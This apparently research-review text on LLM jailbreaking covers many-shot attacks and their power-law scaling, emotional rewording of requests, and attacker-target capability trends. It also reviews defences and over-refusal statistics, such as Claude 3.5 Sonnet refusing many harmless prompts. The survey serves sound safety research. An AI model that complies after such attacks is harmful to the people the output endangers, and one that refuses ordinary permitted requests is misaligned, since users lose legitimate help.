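Many-shot jailbreaking gives the best evidence for a trade-off, because it uses in-context learning to overcome safety training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models a long invented conversation in which an assistant complied with a series of harmful requests, followed by a real request. On several tasks, Claude 2.0 never complied after five examples but did so consistently after 256.

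The effect followed a power law. If P is the probability of a particular harmful reply after n examples, then on average

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

C measures how strongly the model resists at first, and α measures how fast it learns from the examples. K limits how likely the reply can become, however many examples the attacker adds. The table shows P for some invented values, with K set to 0.

| Imaginary model | 1 example | 16 examples | 256 examples |
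|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, α = 0.5 | 2% | 37% | 78% |
| C = 8, α = 0.5 | 0.03% | 14% | 61% |
| C = 4, α = 0.75 | 2% | 61% | 94% |

Safety training raised C, like moving from the first row to the second, so an attacker needed more examples, but it hardly changed α. Even training on refusals of this specific attack didn't slow the model's learning from the attacker's examples.

Larger models fit the third row better. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they learned faster from harmful examples and needed fewer of them. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws, and larger models learned many tasks faster. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is consistent with the Qwen3 base models that learned better from good examples as they grew but did not get better at resisting false ones.

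Curves of the same shape don't prove that the two kinds of learning share a mechanism, however. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four different formulas to the learning curves of seven models, and all four fitted about equally well. One of the formulas treats the model as weighing up which pattern the conversation follows. In simplified form,

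odds of the harmful pattern after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times better each example fits the harmful pattern than the usual one. If r is 2, starting odds of one to a million become even after about 20 examples. Training that cuts the starting odds to one to a billion makes the attacker add only ten more. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuning had lowered the starting odds of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back.

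### Can a defence spare ordinary learning?

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) points out that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of longer inputs. Anil and colleagues also put written warnings before and after the user's text, which cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. They left it to later work to test how the warnings affect the model's usefulness.

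A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, managed to slow the harmful learning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of refusals of many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations, and number sequences that the model had to learn from the prompt how to continue. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model replied appropriately no more than 4% of the time, and the trained model at least 97% of the time. On a harmless task that could be learned only from examples, the trained model did as well as the original.

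As with J-ICL, the training included patterns to follow as well as patterns to ignore. The result is good evidence that a developer can reduce this vulnerability without reducing in-context learning in general. But the model's context window held only about 8,000 tokens, far fewer than those of today's models, and AI judges preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's by more than two to one in long everyday conversations.

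In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refusal to the end of every prompt, without changing the model. The success rate of many-shot jailbreaks fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on general and long-document tests fell by less than a point each. However, they did not test attacks designed to get round this defence.

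Without added defences, the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are much more capable than the two small ones, so the size trend within the Claude 2.0 family doesn't hold across developers. But GPT-4o wasn't robust in general. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded 89.3% of the time against it, compared with 60.0% against Llama 3.1 8B.

### Fearful and curious users

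An attacker can also change the tone of a request, much as the persuasion techniques tested by Meincke and colleagues did. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as fearful, flattering and threatening, and sent them to 16 models. Compliance rose most in Llama 3.2 3B, from 7.0% of one set of requests in their original wording to 64.5% after rewriting.

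That comparison exaggerates the effect of style. A request seems to count toward the 64.5% if any of its 11 versions worked, because no single style averaged more than 13.8% on those requests. The original wording, which had only one chance, averaged about 10%.

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference to the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent plain requests 100 times each, unchanged, and half of the requests produced a harmful reply at least once. The scoring method mattered even more. Attacks in less widely used languages counted as successful 96.0% of the time when the researchers matched keywords, but only 2.7% when an AI judge assessed the replies. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

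Tone still seems to matter. Curious, fearful and compassionate wording worked best, while threats and scolding did worse than the original wording. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the emotional requests in neutral language, average success across the models fell from 36% to 11%, close to the rate for the original requests. This drop suggests that the extra attempts don't fully explain why the emotional requests succeeded more often, although the neutral versions may also have lost some of their harmful content.

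In Panda and Rai's results, jailbreak success doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it fell from 74% against the smallest model to 7% against the largest. But among the Llama models, it was 25.5% at 1 billion parameters, 64.5% at 3 billion, 19.5% at 8 billion and 63.0% at 70 billion. Across the 14 models whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and success is −0.27, well short of statistical significance, and outside the Qwen family it is slightly positive.

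General ability is no better a predictor of how easily a model can be jailbroken. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, complied with 7.0% of the requests, while the far more capable Grok 4 complied with 28.5%.

### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how capability affects jailbreaking. The researchers had language models try to jailbreak other language models, in more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request.

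More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets gave in less often. The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, converted to log-odds, and fitted a separate curve for each target. The typical curve was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's capability − target's capability) − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro succeeds on 31% of requests against a target that also scores 60%, but on only 8% against one that scores 80%. This result would contradict the hypothesis if capability were a good proxy for responsiveness. But MMLU-Pro mostly measures knowledge and reasoning, and developers may have given their more capable models better safety training.

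Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks far better than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B against attacks, and that the Llama 2 models tend to refuse too much.

Capability mattered less in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies published by the research organisation FAR.AI, where it explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (a correlation of about 0.31). Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to companies' investment in defences, such as separate programs that screen conversations for harmful content. The two results may differ because Davies's team looks for reliable, reusable jailbreaks of leading systems. Leading models also differ less in capability than the 29 targets in the other study, so capability can explain less of the variation in their resistance.

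When an attack succeeds, a more capable model can be more useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks lowered performance on ordinary benchmarks by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Attack success rates alone therefore understate the danger from stronger models.

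Reasoning may make a model better at correcting its mistakes but easier to jailbreak. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B replied safely to 75.6% of jailbreak attempts in its ordinary mode and 52.0% in its reasoning mode. Lee found that giving Qwen3-8B room to reason roughly doubled the rate at which it corrected its mistakes. These results fit the hypothesis for one model, but the experiments used different settings. Panfilov and colleagues also cite research in which more reasoning made models harder to jailbreak.

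### Refusing more or judging better?

A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Signal detection theory can distinguish such a model from one with good judgment, because it measures judgment separately from the threshold for refusal. The threshold is how dangerous a request must look before the model refuses it.

*FORTRESS* (2025) tested 26 models on 500 dangerous prompts written by experts and a harmless counterpart for each. Scale Labs reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined a low risk score with the highest over-refusal score of all the models. The table compares it with three others. The last two columns are new calculations, which are rough because they treat the 0-to-100 scores as percentages of prompts.

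| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Discrimination | Threshold for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The safest model refused the most harmless requests, and the riskiest refused the fewest. The four models differ much more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low risk came mainly from caution. OpenAI's o1 had the best balance, with slightly less safety but far fewer needless refusals. But the benchmark's creators chose these models to illustrate different trade-offs, so the other 22 may not show the same pattern.

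*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a broader comparison, found no trade-off on average. Across 21 open models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. Differences in the models' refusal thresholds push this correlation down, while differences in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones push it up. A correlation near zero therefore suggests that the models differed in both.

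| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. Qwen 2.5 7B did very well on both, but the test used existing benchmark prompts rather than attacks tailored to each model. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, jailbreaks reduced Qwen's share of safe replies from 94.8% to 35.4%. Llama 2 7B still replied safely 86.5% of the time, but Panfilov and colleagues describe the Llama 2 models as refusing too much. None of these small models clearly combines strong resistance to jailbreaks with few needless refusals.

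Changing the instructions may not be enough to achieve that combination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that the system prompt affected how readily models refused requests more than how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

A defence can also make a model refuse more harmless questions without ordinary tests showing it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. With two of the defences, models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the same two defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

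Some defences against many-shot jailbreaking make models safer without making them refuse more. Chen and colleagues compared their added example with MUSE, which retrains the model on safety data. MUSE raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%, and the many-shot attack still succeeded 25.0% of the time. With the added example, the model refused 9.2% of the questions and the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery's training reduced needless refusals, and the model still refused plainly harmful requests at least as often as before.
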